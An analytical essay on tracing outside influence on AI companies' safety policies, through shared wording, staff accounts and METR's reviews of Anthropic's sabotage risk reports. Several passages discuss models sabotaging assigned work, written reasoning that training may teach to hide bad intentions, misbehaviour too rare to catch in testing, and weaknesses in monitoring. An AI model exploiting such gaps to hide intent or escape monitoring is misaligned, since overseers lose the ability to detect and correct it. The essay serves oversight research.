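OpenAI was therefore willing to cite sources in this document, so a general rule against citation can't explain why no outside researcher appears. Perhaps no edit was due to one researcher alone. A competitor's published policy is also easier to cite than a conversation, and citing it is less awkward than citing someone who had complained.

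### Google DeepMind's "broader conversation"

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the framework as "informed by the broader conversation" about such documents. The phrase is vague, but a footnote narrows it to six links: a British government paper on emerging safety processes, a page by METR, two pages by Anthropic, one by OpenAI, and the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google.

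Four of the footnote's six links lead to AI companies or their own association. Google DeepMind doesn't connect any of the links to a particular edit, and one is Anthropic's running page of RSP updates. The footnote is decent evidence that Google DeepMind follows what its peers publish. It acknowledges METR by name but doesn't credit it with a particular edit. It offers no evidence that criticism from bloggers and academics influenced the framework, although they may well have thought they were part of the broader conversation.

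The company's announcement of version 3.0 is even less specific. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the update built on "ongoing collaborations with experts across industry, academia and government". In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a short passage on version 3.1 to the same page and left the old acknowledgement in place. A reader who doesn't notice the two dates could easily think those experts had helped with version 3.1.

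The same announcement gives more specific credit to the company's own staff. Version 3.0 introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Flynn and colleagues wrote "builds on and operationalizes research we've done". A few months earlier, thezvi had written that persuasion was missing from other companies' frameworks and "needs to be included", so he could point to a recommendation followed by a matching edit. That credit doesn't prove that outside critics had no effect, since a company may prefer to credit its own researchers. But anyone attributing the edit to thezvi would be contradicting the only explanation the company gave, with no evidence beyond the matching topic.

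### RSP 3.2, an edit without a source

Version 3.2 of the RSP contains a substantive change but doesn't credit anyone for it. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and made regular briefings for the Trust a formal requirement. Anthropic's web page and changelog describe this in nearly the same sentence, without giving a reason or a source.

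The Trust's power to request a review matters because, under the current text, Anthropic must otherwise arrange a full external review only if a Risk Report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions. The Trust can now ask for a review when neither is true. This only partly provides the independent review that Williams and Freund wanted, because a review that the Trust requests may be private, in which case the public might never read it.

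The table of contents of version 3.0 already lists a section on selecting external reviewers, so comments made after its release cannot have prompted that section. The word "formalizes" also suggests that Anthropic was briefing the Trust before it wrote the practice down.

The Trust itself is an obvious candidate for the source, since the board consults it on changes to the RSP and this change gave it more power. The changelog would look the same whether the trustees asked for that power in a meeting or somebody at Anthropic read Williams and Freund and took their complaint to the board.

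How much Anthropic's silence counts against outside influence depends on how often the company credits outsiders for edits they prompt. Suppose it does so for a share *c* of those edits and never credits outsiders falsely. Silence then multiplies the odds of outside influence by 1 − *c*, so the odds hardly change if *c* is 0.1 but fall to a fifth if *c* is 0.8. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure. It isn't zero, because Anthropic had credited readers only 27 days earlier, but that was for clarifications, and it's easier to thank someone for finding an unclear sentence than for pointing out that management needed another check. The silence about version 3.2 is probably very weak evidence against the critics' influence.

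### METR's part in the first RSP

Anthropic gave much more credit in 2023. In version 1.0, it wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and ARC Evals was the centre's evaluation team, which later became METR. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and wrote that it had consulted both Christiano and the team on its tests for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

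When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that had inspired its own approach. In a statement for the British AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic again wrote that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies. Karnofsky later described developing and pitching the idea with METR in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which is consistent with both statements. Outsiders almost certainly influenced the first RSP, though Anthropic also named government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States as an influence.

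Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR published its own proposal a week later. Without the acknowledgements, these dates would suggest that METR imitated Anthropic.

Adopting an outsider's proposal is still different from answering a critique. METR had no earlier RSP to object to, so no objection could have caused a revision. The counterfactual effect is also much larger, since without METR Anthropic might have had no such policy in 2023, or a quite different one. A constructive suggestion counts as a critique only if it addresses a document that already exists, as Williams and Freund's did when they suggested minimum staffing for Anthropic's safety goals.

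Companies also have different reasons for crediting collaborators and critics. Anthropic could thank METR for a good idea without admitting a mistake, but thanking a critic for a correction would mean admitting one. Acknowledgements therefore probably overstate collaborators' influence relative to critics'. The origin of the RSP is good evidence that a company will take up an idea from outsiders it works with, but much weaker evidence of how the same company responds to people who tell it that its policy is bad.

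The credit didn't last, either. The introduction to version 3.4 mentions neither METR nor ARC Evals, and Anthropic's changelog describes version 1.0 only as "Initial version." METR's most specific credit was for the autonomous replication threshold. After about a year, in version 2.0, Anthropic demoted that threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further evaluation but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. An investigator has to look for acknowledgements in every version, because a later drafter may have removed them.

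### How to test shared wording

When a company credits nobody, its wording may still reveal a source. The first step is to find the earliest use of the phrase, including in drafts and private proposals, since the METR case shows that whoever publishes an idea first may not have been the first to have it. The second is to check whether the critic was quoting the company. A blogger who attacks a clause will usually repeat its wording, and the match is then no evidence that the blogger influenced the company.

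The second step is to count how common the phrase was before the revision. Later uses don't belong in the count, because they may be copies themselves. If a share *p* of comparable documents would contain the phrase without any copying, finding it in the new version multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1/*p*. For example, finding a phrase that half of them would contain anyway at most doubles the odds.

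The next step is to look for a common source, such as a standard, a law or a template. In version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic wrote that "safety case methodologies" had inspired its new evaluation process. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and engineers in other dangerous industries wrote them long before AI companies did. If a critic had recommended safety cases to Anthropic in 2024, the critic and the company would have used the same term, but they could both have taken it from engineering.

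Templates cause the same problem with headings. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy that any company may copy, with headings on risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance. Eight months later, Google DeepMind used "Risk Identification" and "Risk Acceptance Determination" as headings in version 3.1. Google DeepMind may have copied METR, but its drafters could also have read the main source of METR's template, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

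Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework contains both a rare phrase and a common one, which makes it a good text to test.

| | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | "Capability thresholds" |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known use in a company's policy | Meta, 3 February 2025 | Anthropic, 19 September 2023 |
| Frequency before 15 April 2025 | Rare | Common |
| Surrounding text | Closely matches Meta's | Nothing distinctive |
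| Likely common source | None known | The general vocabulary of such policies |
| OpenAI's own statement | Credits Meta in part | None |
| Conclusion | OpenAI took it from Meta | The phrase identifies no source |

The surrounding text is the best evidence in the first column. Two of Meta's (2025) four criteria for including a risk were "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI used both labels 71 days later and kept most of the definitions. Both documents call a harm irremediable if it is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". Two teams might choose the same label by chance, but they would be unlikely to write the same definitions too. OpenAI's footnote confirms the connection, so the test is correct in this known case.

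The phrase "capability thresholds" fails at the second step. METR lists capability thresholds first among the elements common to twelve companies' policies, and Anthropic was using the phrase 19 months before OpenAI's revision. If a critic had urged OpenAI in 2024 to adopt clear capability thresholds, the phrase's appearance in version 2 would not be evidence that the critique had influenced OpenAI.

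Some matches are harder to judge. In 2023, Anthropic gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. When OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with thousands of people in version 2, its definition of severe harm matched Anthropic's examples in scale, with thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, but anyone who has to put a number on "many" is quite likely to choose thousands. OpenAI also credited nobody for this change, though it credited Anthropic and Meta elsewhere in the document.

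Rare phrases also become less useful for attribution over time. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) describes impacts that "could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible". A company that wrote something similar in 2026 could have taken the wording from Meta, OpenAI or the Forum. The wording could also have come from an AI model that helped with the drafting, in which case the company's staff may never have read the original.

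Meta later seems to have borrowed from OpenAI in turn. In the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to explain how it will "confirm internally and demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI had written "confirm internally and show externally". Both companies also mention risks that need more research and threat modelling "before they can be rigorously measured". METR still listed Meta's policy under its old title in December 2025, so OpenAI's wording is almost certainly older. Meta put no credit next to either passage, so the matching words are the only sign to a reader that OpenAI's text had reached Meta's drafters.

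Even when one document is proven to have borrowed from another, the borrowing may explain only the wording of a change and not the decision to make it. thezvi concluded that the "instantaneous or irremediable" test was the only technical ground he could find for dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. He had already "savaged" Meta over the same test, so OpenAI adopted it after a public attack on it, though its drafters may not have seen the attack. Meta's policy may have convinced OpenAI that persuasion didn't belong in the framework, or OpenAI may have decided that first and then used Meta's criteria to justify it. The matching text would be the same in both cases.

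## What staff say about why a document changed

Shared wording can show where a sentence came from, but not why the company changed the document. The people who drafted or approved it may know, and some of them discuss the change in blog posts, podcasts, interviews and replies to critics. Their accounts are often the best evidence outsiders have. But these people have reputations to protect, often have a financial stake in the company, and may be recalling a decision from a year ago.

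### Questions to ask about a statement

What a staff member can explain about a change depends first on which parts of the process they were present for. A drafter can explain why a clause was in the draft but may not know why the board approved it. A chief executive may know why the company wanted the clause without having seen the email that suggested it, and a spokesperson may know neither the company's reasons nor where the suggestion came from.

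The date of the statement matters too. On release day, staff speak as part of a publicity effort. Years later, they have told the story many times and may remember it better than the events. Statements made before the decision are more useful than these later ones, because the speaker couldn't yet fit them to the outcome.

Staff may also have something to gain from the explanation they give. Attributing a change to experience makes the company look thoughtful, while crediting a critic makes it look open-minded, which is especially useful if that critic is about to review the next version. A statement that hurts the speaker or the employer is more believable, but only about what it admits. For example, a drafter's admission that the old policy had serious flaws doesn't make their account of who noticed those flaws more reliable.

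A staff member's explanation is also more credible if an independent account agrees with it. Colleagues who attended the same briefing will tell the same story whether or not it is true, so their agreement is weak evidence, and disagreement between them is often more informative.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of the RSP is a good case to practise on because several people at Anthropic explained it publicly and their explanations differ.

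In earlier versions, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised not to train or deploy a model that called for a higher level until that level's safeguards were in place. ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people with modest skills from getting help with chemical and biological weapons, has applied to some models since May 2025. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept those protections but dropped the promise and the higher levels. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model.

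Williams and Freund explain that the first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version on, Anthropic could also loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers who thought the old policy was unconditional had missed a footnote, though Anthropic did little to correct them.

Some of Anthropic's deletions got less attention. It dropped its promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It also removed its references to cyber operations and took radiological and nuclear weapons off its list of risks. Neither its announcement nor Karnofsky's post explains the cyber and weapons removals, so staff testimony doesn't help attribute them.

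Besides the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems in a position to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and three commitments that depend on competitors. Under one of these, if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

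### The company's reasons and Karnofsky's

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. The second was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In the policy, the company described the change as "driven by a collective action problem". Neither document names an outside critic.

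Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME much the same. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the interview came out on 24 February 2026, the same day as the announcement. Kaplan's statement therefore adds little support, since the two are close to being a single company statement.

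Holden Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, came out the same day, but he wrote it in his own name and with a different emphasis. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change in February. He writes that, in his mind, the revision was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. The ASL-4 goals were so far out of reach that staff could either pursue long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. The old policy also discouraged candour, because Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them.

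He also said the change wasn't prompted by the risk from current AI systems becoming high, which he doesn't believe has happened. Nor was it prompted by a sudden realisation that strong regulation wasn't coming, since he thinks that had been clear for some time.

This need not contradict Anthropic's list of reasons, which included the political climate, because a cause can be either a standing condition or a trigger. The climate had been hostile for a while, but it could still be a cause, since without it Anthropic might have kept its old policy and waited for governments to impose the same rules on everyone. Anyone who claims that a critic influenced the change needs to specify whether the critic affected the condition or the trigger. A critic who convinced Anthropic in 2024 that regulation was unlikely would have a different claim to influence from one who pointed out that the thresholds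 rewarded optimistic test results.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, gave more weight to politics. In a comment below the post, he wrote that the case for RSPs had depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation. That had become extremely unlikely, "and thus" version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. Karnofsky writes in a footnote that people tell different stories of "what changed" because they had different ideas of what RSPs were for when Anthropic adopted the first one. He believes that both his account and the company's are honest. That seems plausible, so different explanations from two colleagues don't necessarily mean that either is lying.

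The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his explanation eight months later, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed version 3.0 among the company's failings. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three other items on the list better, but defended the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He was in a position to know why the document changed, because under the RSP the chief executive is one of the two people who propose changes. But he was answering an attack, around the time the company was filing to sell shares to the public. He was also defending the decision, and his defence may not be the reason it was made.

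### How far to trust Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky led the drafting, so he was about as close to the process as any witness outsiders will get. But he reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board approved the policy. He can say why he proposed the change, but he doesn't explain why the board agreed to it.

He had reasons to make the revision look good. It was largely his own work, and one commenter pointed out that he stood to gain from Anthropic's stock market listing through his marriage. But he also made several admissions that the company left out of its announcement. He held Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. His remark about pressure is more damaging because it gives readers reason to doubt the company's past risk assessments, though he denied that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls and later explained that he meant psychological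 pressure, not orders from executives. An employee who only wanted to protect the company would hardly have mentioned the pressure, so he very probably did see the old thresholds as a problem.

Some of the experience he cites came after February 2025, a problem he doesn't discuss. He supports his point about ambiguous evidence with the nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. He also says ASL-4 preparation lacked the urgency of the earlier push for ASL-3, and much of that experience probably dates from after May as well. This later experience could explain why he kept going, or why others came to agree with him, but not why he started. His post is therefore better evidence of what he thought in February 2026 than of what he thought a year earlier.

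No one outside the company confirms the February 2025 date either, and several claims about influence depend on it. Colleagues could easily contradict the date if it were wrong, which makes it more credible.

| Claim | After Karnofsky's account | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A critique published after February 2025 started the rewrite | Much weaker, if his date is right | A memo or message from February 2025 |
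| Threats from the US Department of Defense started it | Much weaker for the same reason, though they could have affected the release date | The date of board approval |
| Critics taught him that the hardest security goals were out of reach | Weaker, since he recalls having doubts in 2023 | His emails from 2023 |
| A critique from before February 2025 helped change his mind | Open | What he read and whom he met in 2023 and 2024 |
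| Outsiders persuaded other leaders or the board | Open, since he speaks only for himself | Accounts from board members and trustees |
| A critique from 2025 shaped the Roadmap, the Risk Reports or external review | Open | Successive drafts |
| People who saw previews influenced how he explained the change | Stronger | The feedback itself |

The claim about the Defense Department comes from an Enterprise AI World headline that placed the rollback "amid" the department's threats, a word that suggests a cause without asserting one. If Karnofsky had already been working on the change for a year, the threats didn't start it.

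The most interesting open claim is that critics had influence before February 2025, because Karnofsky recalls hearing criticism in that period. He writes that in 2023 many people assumed RSPs were meant to bring about a voluntary pause and objected that this was unrealistic. But he says that such a pause was never a core goal, and METR's 2023 proposal, which he had helped develop, already let a company keep going if less careful competitors raced ahead. He also thought at the time that a company couldn't protect its models from state-backed thieves if very powerful AI arrived soon, though he supported that goal anyway. The critics may therefore have been telling him what he already believed.

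Karnofsky hadn't expected people to treat RSPs as hard unilateral commitments that would be very difficult to revise. Outsiders who held Anthropic to the letter of its policy helped create that expectation, as did employees who described the policy as binding. By his account, some of the people who defended the pause promise most firmly may have contributed to its removal, an effect that critics are unlikely to cite when applying for funding.

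The previews probably influenced Anthropic's explanation of the change more than the policy itself. While gathering private feedback on the previews, Karnofsky got many questions about why Anthropic hadn't framed the change differently, and he answers one of them in his post. This is decent evidence that the feedback influenced what the company says about its policy, which is the weakest kind of influence. Karnofsky doesn't say who gave the feedback or whether it changed any of the text.

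Karnofsky's post is also relevant to Williams and Freund's complaint about the lack of outside review. He wrote on release day that the threshold for requiring review should ideally be lower, attributed it partly to a lack of time, and suggested that a version 3.1 might fix it. So at least one influential employee wanted more outside review before Williams and Freund published, and before Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews in version 3.2. This makes it less likely that Williams and Freund changed the direction of the policy, although somebody who saw a preview could have raised the same point with Karnofsky earlier.

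### Reasons people give and reasons they act on

In *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs discusses the same problem in government. Politicians have strong incentives to justify their choices by the public good and hide selfish motives, and Jacobs warns that they may do the same in memoirs and interviews years later. To show that an idea caused a decision, an investigator must therefore establish that the decision-makers held the idea, that they applied it to this decision, and that it wasn't simply a product of their material circumstances. A critic who claims influence must also show that the decision-makers got the idea from them.

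Jacobs generally trusts private statements more than public ones, because people trying to reach a decision together have reason to be candid. By that reasoning, a margin comment on an early draft of version 3.0 would be better evidence of why the document changed than anything Anthropic published about that version. The reasoning holds only if the speakers are really deliberating. People also try to win arguments in closed meetings, and they may keep or release records selectively.

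What staff tell an outsider in private doesn't count as evidence of why a document changed. A critic who left a long comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and who claims to have foreseen the retreat on security, reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. The critic had been pressing them about a different promise that Anthropic seemed to have broken, so the employees had a motive to make the RSP sound firm. Anyone who trusted those conversations over the published text would have been misled, because the text gave Anthropic a way out.

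The absence of an argument from private records can also be evidence. When German officials designed the world's first public pension scheme in the 1880s, they never discussed the possibility that a later government might raid the fund. Jacobs takes this as a sign that they thought of pensions as ordinary insurance. He can infer this because the transcripts are fairly complete and cover several bodies, and some of the speakers would have won support by raising the danger. If Anthropic's complete drafting record survived and nobody in it used a critic's argument, even where it would have helped their case, that would be strong evidence against the claim that the critic prompted the change.

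Another of Jacobs's tests is to find when an option was dropped and who had been involved by then. In the 1920s, British ministers proposed a pension scheme that would build up a fund. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they didn't trust politicians to leave the money alone, and Jacobs found no sign that anyone considered it again. The civil servants' beliefs therefore explain the decision better than the ministers' wish for votes, unless the civil servants were anticipating what the ministers really wanted. Applying the test to version 3.0 means finding when Anthropic dropped the pause promise from the draft for good. A critic who first reached Anthropic after that could not have influenced the decision to drop it, though they could have influenced other parts of the policy.

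Investigators can also follow the people who carry an idea from one institution to another. Jacobs gives the example of the economists who took Keynes's ideas into American government agencies in the 1930s. These people's earlier writing is useful because it shows what they believed before they had a position to defend. Karnofsky, for example, worked with METR, then began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first RSP, and then joined the company. His view that careful companies shouldn't have to stop alone fits the exit clause in METR's 2023 proposal, so he probably brought that view with him.

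Leaders may choose carriers whose views they already share. Anthropic's leaders might have already wanted to drop the pause promise and given Karnofsky the job because they knew he had doubts about it. His ideas, and any critic who influenced them, would then explain much less of the change, because the leaders would otherwise have found someone else. Karnofsky describes a long and difficult process that he wishes had gone much faster. This is some evidence that the leaders had not already decided, although objections from staff could also have caused the delay.

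Finally, Jacobs compares the stated motive for a decision with its details, especially those that burden the company. If Anthropic had only wanted freedom from its old promise, it would have had little reason to commit to regular public Risk Reports or to delaying development when it has a clear lead. Those additions fit Karnofsky's account. The high bar for mandatory outside review fits it less well, since a company would choose that kind of limit for its own convenience. Most likely, both motives played a part.

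### An interview protocol

If an interviewer opens with "Did Smith's critique influence this section?", a polite employee will tend to say yes and a defensive one will tend to say no. Either may then remember events in a way that fits the answer. It is better to ask for the sequence of events first and name the critic only late in the interview.

1. What was your part in the revision, and between which dates?
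2. What did you think the policy was for when you first worked on it?
3. When did you first hear that this passage might change, and from whom?
4. What happened next, step by step, until the text was final?
5. Which alternatives did people drop along the way, and at what point?
6. Whom outside the company did you read or talk to in those months?
7. Which of these dates can you check against a draft, a message or a calendar?
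8. Here are six critiques of the old version. Which had you read before the text was final, and what did you do as a result?
9. Who would tell this story differently?

The second question follows from Karnofsky's footnote, because how people first understood the policy affects which reason they later put first. The list in the eighth question should include the critique under investigation and at least one published too late to have influenced the change. A witness who also remembers acting on the late critique is guessing or trying to be kind. Naming the right critic in answer to the sixth question, before seeing any list, is much stronger evidence than recognising the name in the eighth.

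Investigators should ask anonymous sources the same questions, and have to judge the answers for readers. They should at least publish what kind of job the source had, whether the source saw drafts, and whether the source knows the critic personally. Two anonymous employees count as one source if both heard the story from the same colleague. The reports of a dozen conversations below Karnofsky's post also come from one person, the critic, who has a stake in the argument. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, and mostly just one public exchange with Hubinger. That exchange is stronger evidence than the other conversations combined because anyone can read it, although Hubinger says that the critic misread it. An anonymous statement can lead an investigator to a document or a second witness, but it shouldn't be the only support for naming a critic as the cause.

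Employees who used to be critics need a separate timeline, since only what they argued before joining counts as outside critique. Karnofsky's months as an adviser are a borderline case, so anyone making a claim about that period should say so and state whether the company was paying him. Former critics may also give old friends too much credit or exaggerate how consistent they have been. Their earlier writing helps check for both, since a later critique can't have given them a view they had already published. It is most useful to ask them about a change of mind. Karnofsky writes that he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he used to believe. He attributes this largely to watching the old RSP in use, but he doesn't say when his doubts began or whether anyone outside Anthropic had raised them with him first.

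## When an outside reviewer and the developer both leave a record

When a developer invites an outside group to review a draft, investigators depend less on memory because the draft, the objection, the company's reply and the revised draft may all exist in writing, with dates. The first draft is the most valuable of these because it shows what the company was ready to write before the reviewer objected. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing what the document would have said without the objection.

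METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. METR publishes these reviews, usually with an account of what it saw and when each side sent the other a draft.

### The pilot report of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work people gave them. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presents the report as practice for requirements the RSP might later impose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR saw: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and checked the answers by interviewing an employee who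 hadn't seen them.

Part of the checklist covered the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Staff can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it is unreliable if training has taught the model to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, it admitted to internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and said that the work with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices".

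This is very strong evidence of influence. The first checklist answer shows what Anthropic believed before METR questioned it, the correction weakened one of the report's arguments, and both sides give the same account. An internal team was reviewing the report at the same time and might have found the mistake later, but Anthropic credits METR's questions. The claim about practices is narrower. "Accelerate" describes an effect on timing, so Anthropic may already have been planning those changes.

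An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. (METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the report's main conclusion.) These totals don't show exactly how many issues Anthropic fixed. Some of the 12 issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone, and Anthropic also dealt with points that METR had raised only in calls or messages.

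One small request can be traced to the final text. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how Opus 4 differed from other models. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, along with some details on Opus 4.1. METR attributes this addition to its recommendation.

METR's official review began on 20 August, but a few of its staff had already commented on earlier drafts as individuals. Comparing the August draft, the first in this record, with the final report could therefore understate METR's influence.

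### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages that it had redacted from the public version. METR asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) therefore has two versions, one for each of Anthropic's texts, and METR advises readers to use the February version. Since the same reviewers applied the same categories both times, most of the differences between them should come from changes in Anthropic's text.

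An appendix lists the differences. METR dropped two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that it had already settled with Anthropic in private. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed the risk of bad goals mainly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could also produce them. The other was that two sections should specify, in testable terms, the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Anthropic had satisfied METR about those two sections but not about the wider problem, since METR's March review still complained of "a relative lack of falsifiable predictions" about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could manage.

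The appendix reproduces METR's objections but not Anthropic's new sentences, so it doesn't show how Anthropic responded to them. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its claim that poisoned training data would struggle to compete with ordinary data. Anthropic could have answered by adding the reasoning or by deleting the claim, and only comparing the two reports would show which it did.

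METR sometimes withdrew an objection because of information that Anthropic gave it but left out of the report. For example, METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. It dropped the point after Anthropic explained the cause privately, and Anthropic did not change the document. Counting withdrawn objections as revisions will therefore overstate METR's influence.

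In one such case the private answer did end up in the report. Anthropic had written that it got unreliable results from a test of whether a model could misbehave too rarely to be caught in testing. METR thought the report should state the score anyway. Anthropic told METR that the score was low, then added information to the March version that led METR to remove the issue. The change is tiny, but the objection, the reply and the edit are all on record.

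All nine of METR's recommendations reappear in the March review. One is that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of the 10% it had been covering. METR also wanted Anthropic to restore an assumption from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, and Anthropic had not done so by 3 March. But Anthropic had only six days between receiving the draft review and returning its revision, which is enough time to rewrite paragraphs but not to run most new experiments. The unchanged list is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic did later.

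METR had advised Anthropic to have people attack its monitoring systems to find weaknesses, and METR published the results of such an exercise on 26 March. The exercise took three weeks, so it must have begun by 5 March, at most eight days after Anthropic received the draft review. Anthropic appears to have followed the recommendation almost at once, although it and METR may well have arranged the exercise before the review, in which case METR was recommending something it knew was coming. The date of their agreement would show whether they did.

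METR writes that Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's correspondence and draft review. The main rival explanation is again that the internal review team, whose draft METR also saw, prompted the changes. If that team raised the same objections, either review might have been enough to produce the changes. Comparing the two lists of objections would show how many of the changes could have come only from METR.

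### The miscounted survey answer

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's argument in that section rested mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. In its summary, Anthropic wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

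Five of the 16 participants had first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic then asked them what they meant. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50%. It also pointed out that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of the report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

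METR began this review on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and gave Anthropic two finished reviews on 27 April. One assessed the report as it stood that day. The other assessed the version METR expected after corrections, so METR dropped its points about the miscount and the missing word.

The updated review shows that METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, but not that Anthropic did so. In its introduction to the two reviews, METR promised another if the new public version contained changes that affected its opinions. Its list of publications up to November includes no such review, which is what one would see whether Anthropic had made the expected edits or none at all. To find out whether Anthropic made the correction, an investigator would have to compare the current public report with a copy saved before 27 April.

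Anthropic did correct the February report on another point. It later raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Someone searching for a correction to the February report could easily find this one and credit METR with it, though it is unrelated to the survey.

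METR's more serious objections were to the survey. The lowest answer staff could choose was "below 50%", so sixteen reassuring answers were compatible with quite a high risk. The title and heading they saw might also have nudged them towards ruling out the danger. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as METR's own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research.

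METR also recommended reporting indicators that give earlier warning of accelerating progress. If a later Risk Report includes such indicators, the case for crediting METR will be modest, because Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration internally and shared some results with METR during this review.

### What became of METR's requests

| METR's request | Anthropic's response on record | Outcome |
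|---|---|---|
| Give details of training pressure on written reasoning (2025) | Investigated, corrected its first answer and revised the report | Adopted |
| Summarise redacted evidence on differences between models (2025) | Added a description to the public report | Adopted |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning (2025) | Suggested steps in this direction for future models | Partly adopted |
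| Consider sources of bad goals besides reinforcement learning (February 2026) | Revised the text, after which METR dropped the issue | Adopted |
| Report the score on the test of rare misbehaviour (February 2026) | Answered privately, then added information | Adopted |
| Make testable claims about the abilities sabotage requires (February 2026) | Revised the text, but METR still found too few testable predictions | Partly adopted |
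| Restore the assumption about other developers' use of Claude (February 2026) | No change by 3 March | Open |
| Monitor nearly all use of Claude Code (February 2026) | No change by 3 March | Open |
| Correct the survey count and add "modest" (April 2026) | METR expected both edits | Unconfirmed |

No row has the outcome "declined", because METR's appendices record no outright refusals, and a request that Anthropic had not met after six days may still have been pending. Most of the requests that Anthropic adopted were for better explanation or disclosure, which take little effort. A reviewer can raise its adoption rate by making easier requests, so the rate is a poor measure of influence.

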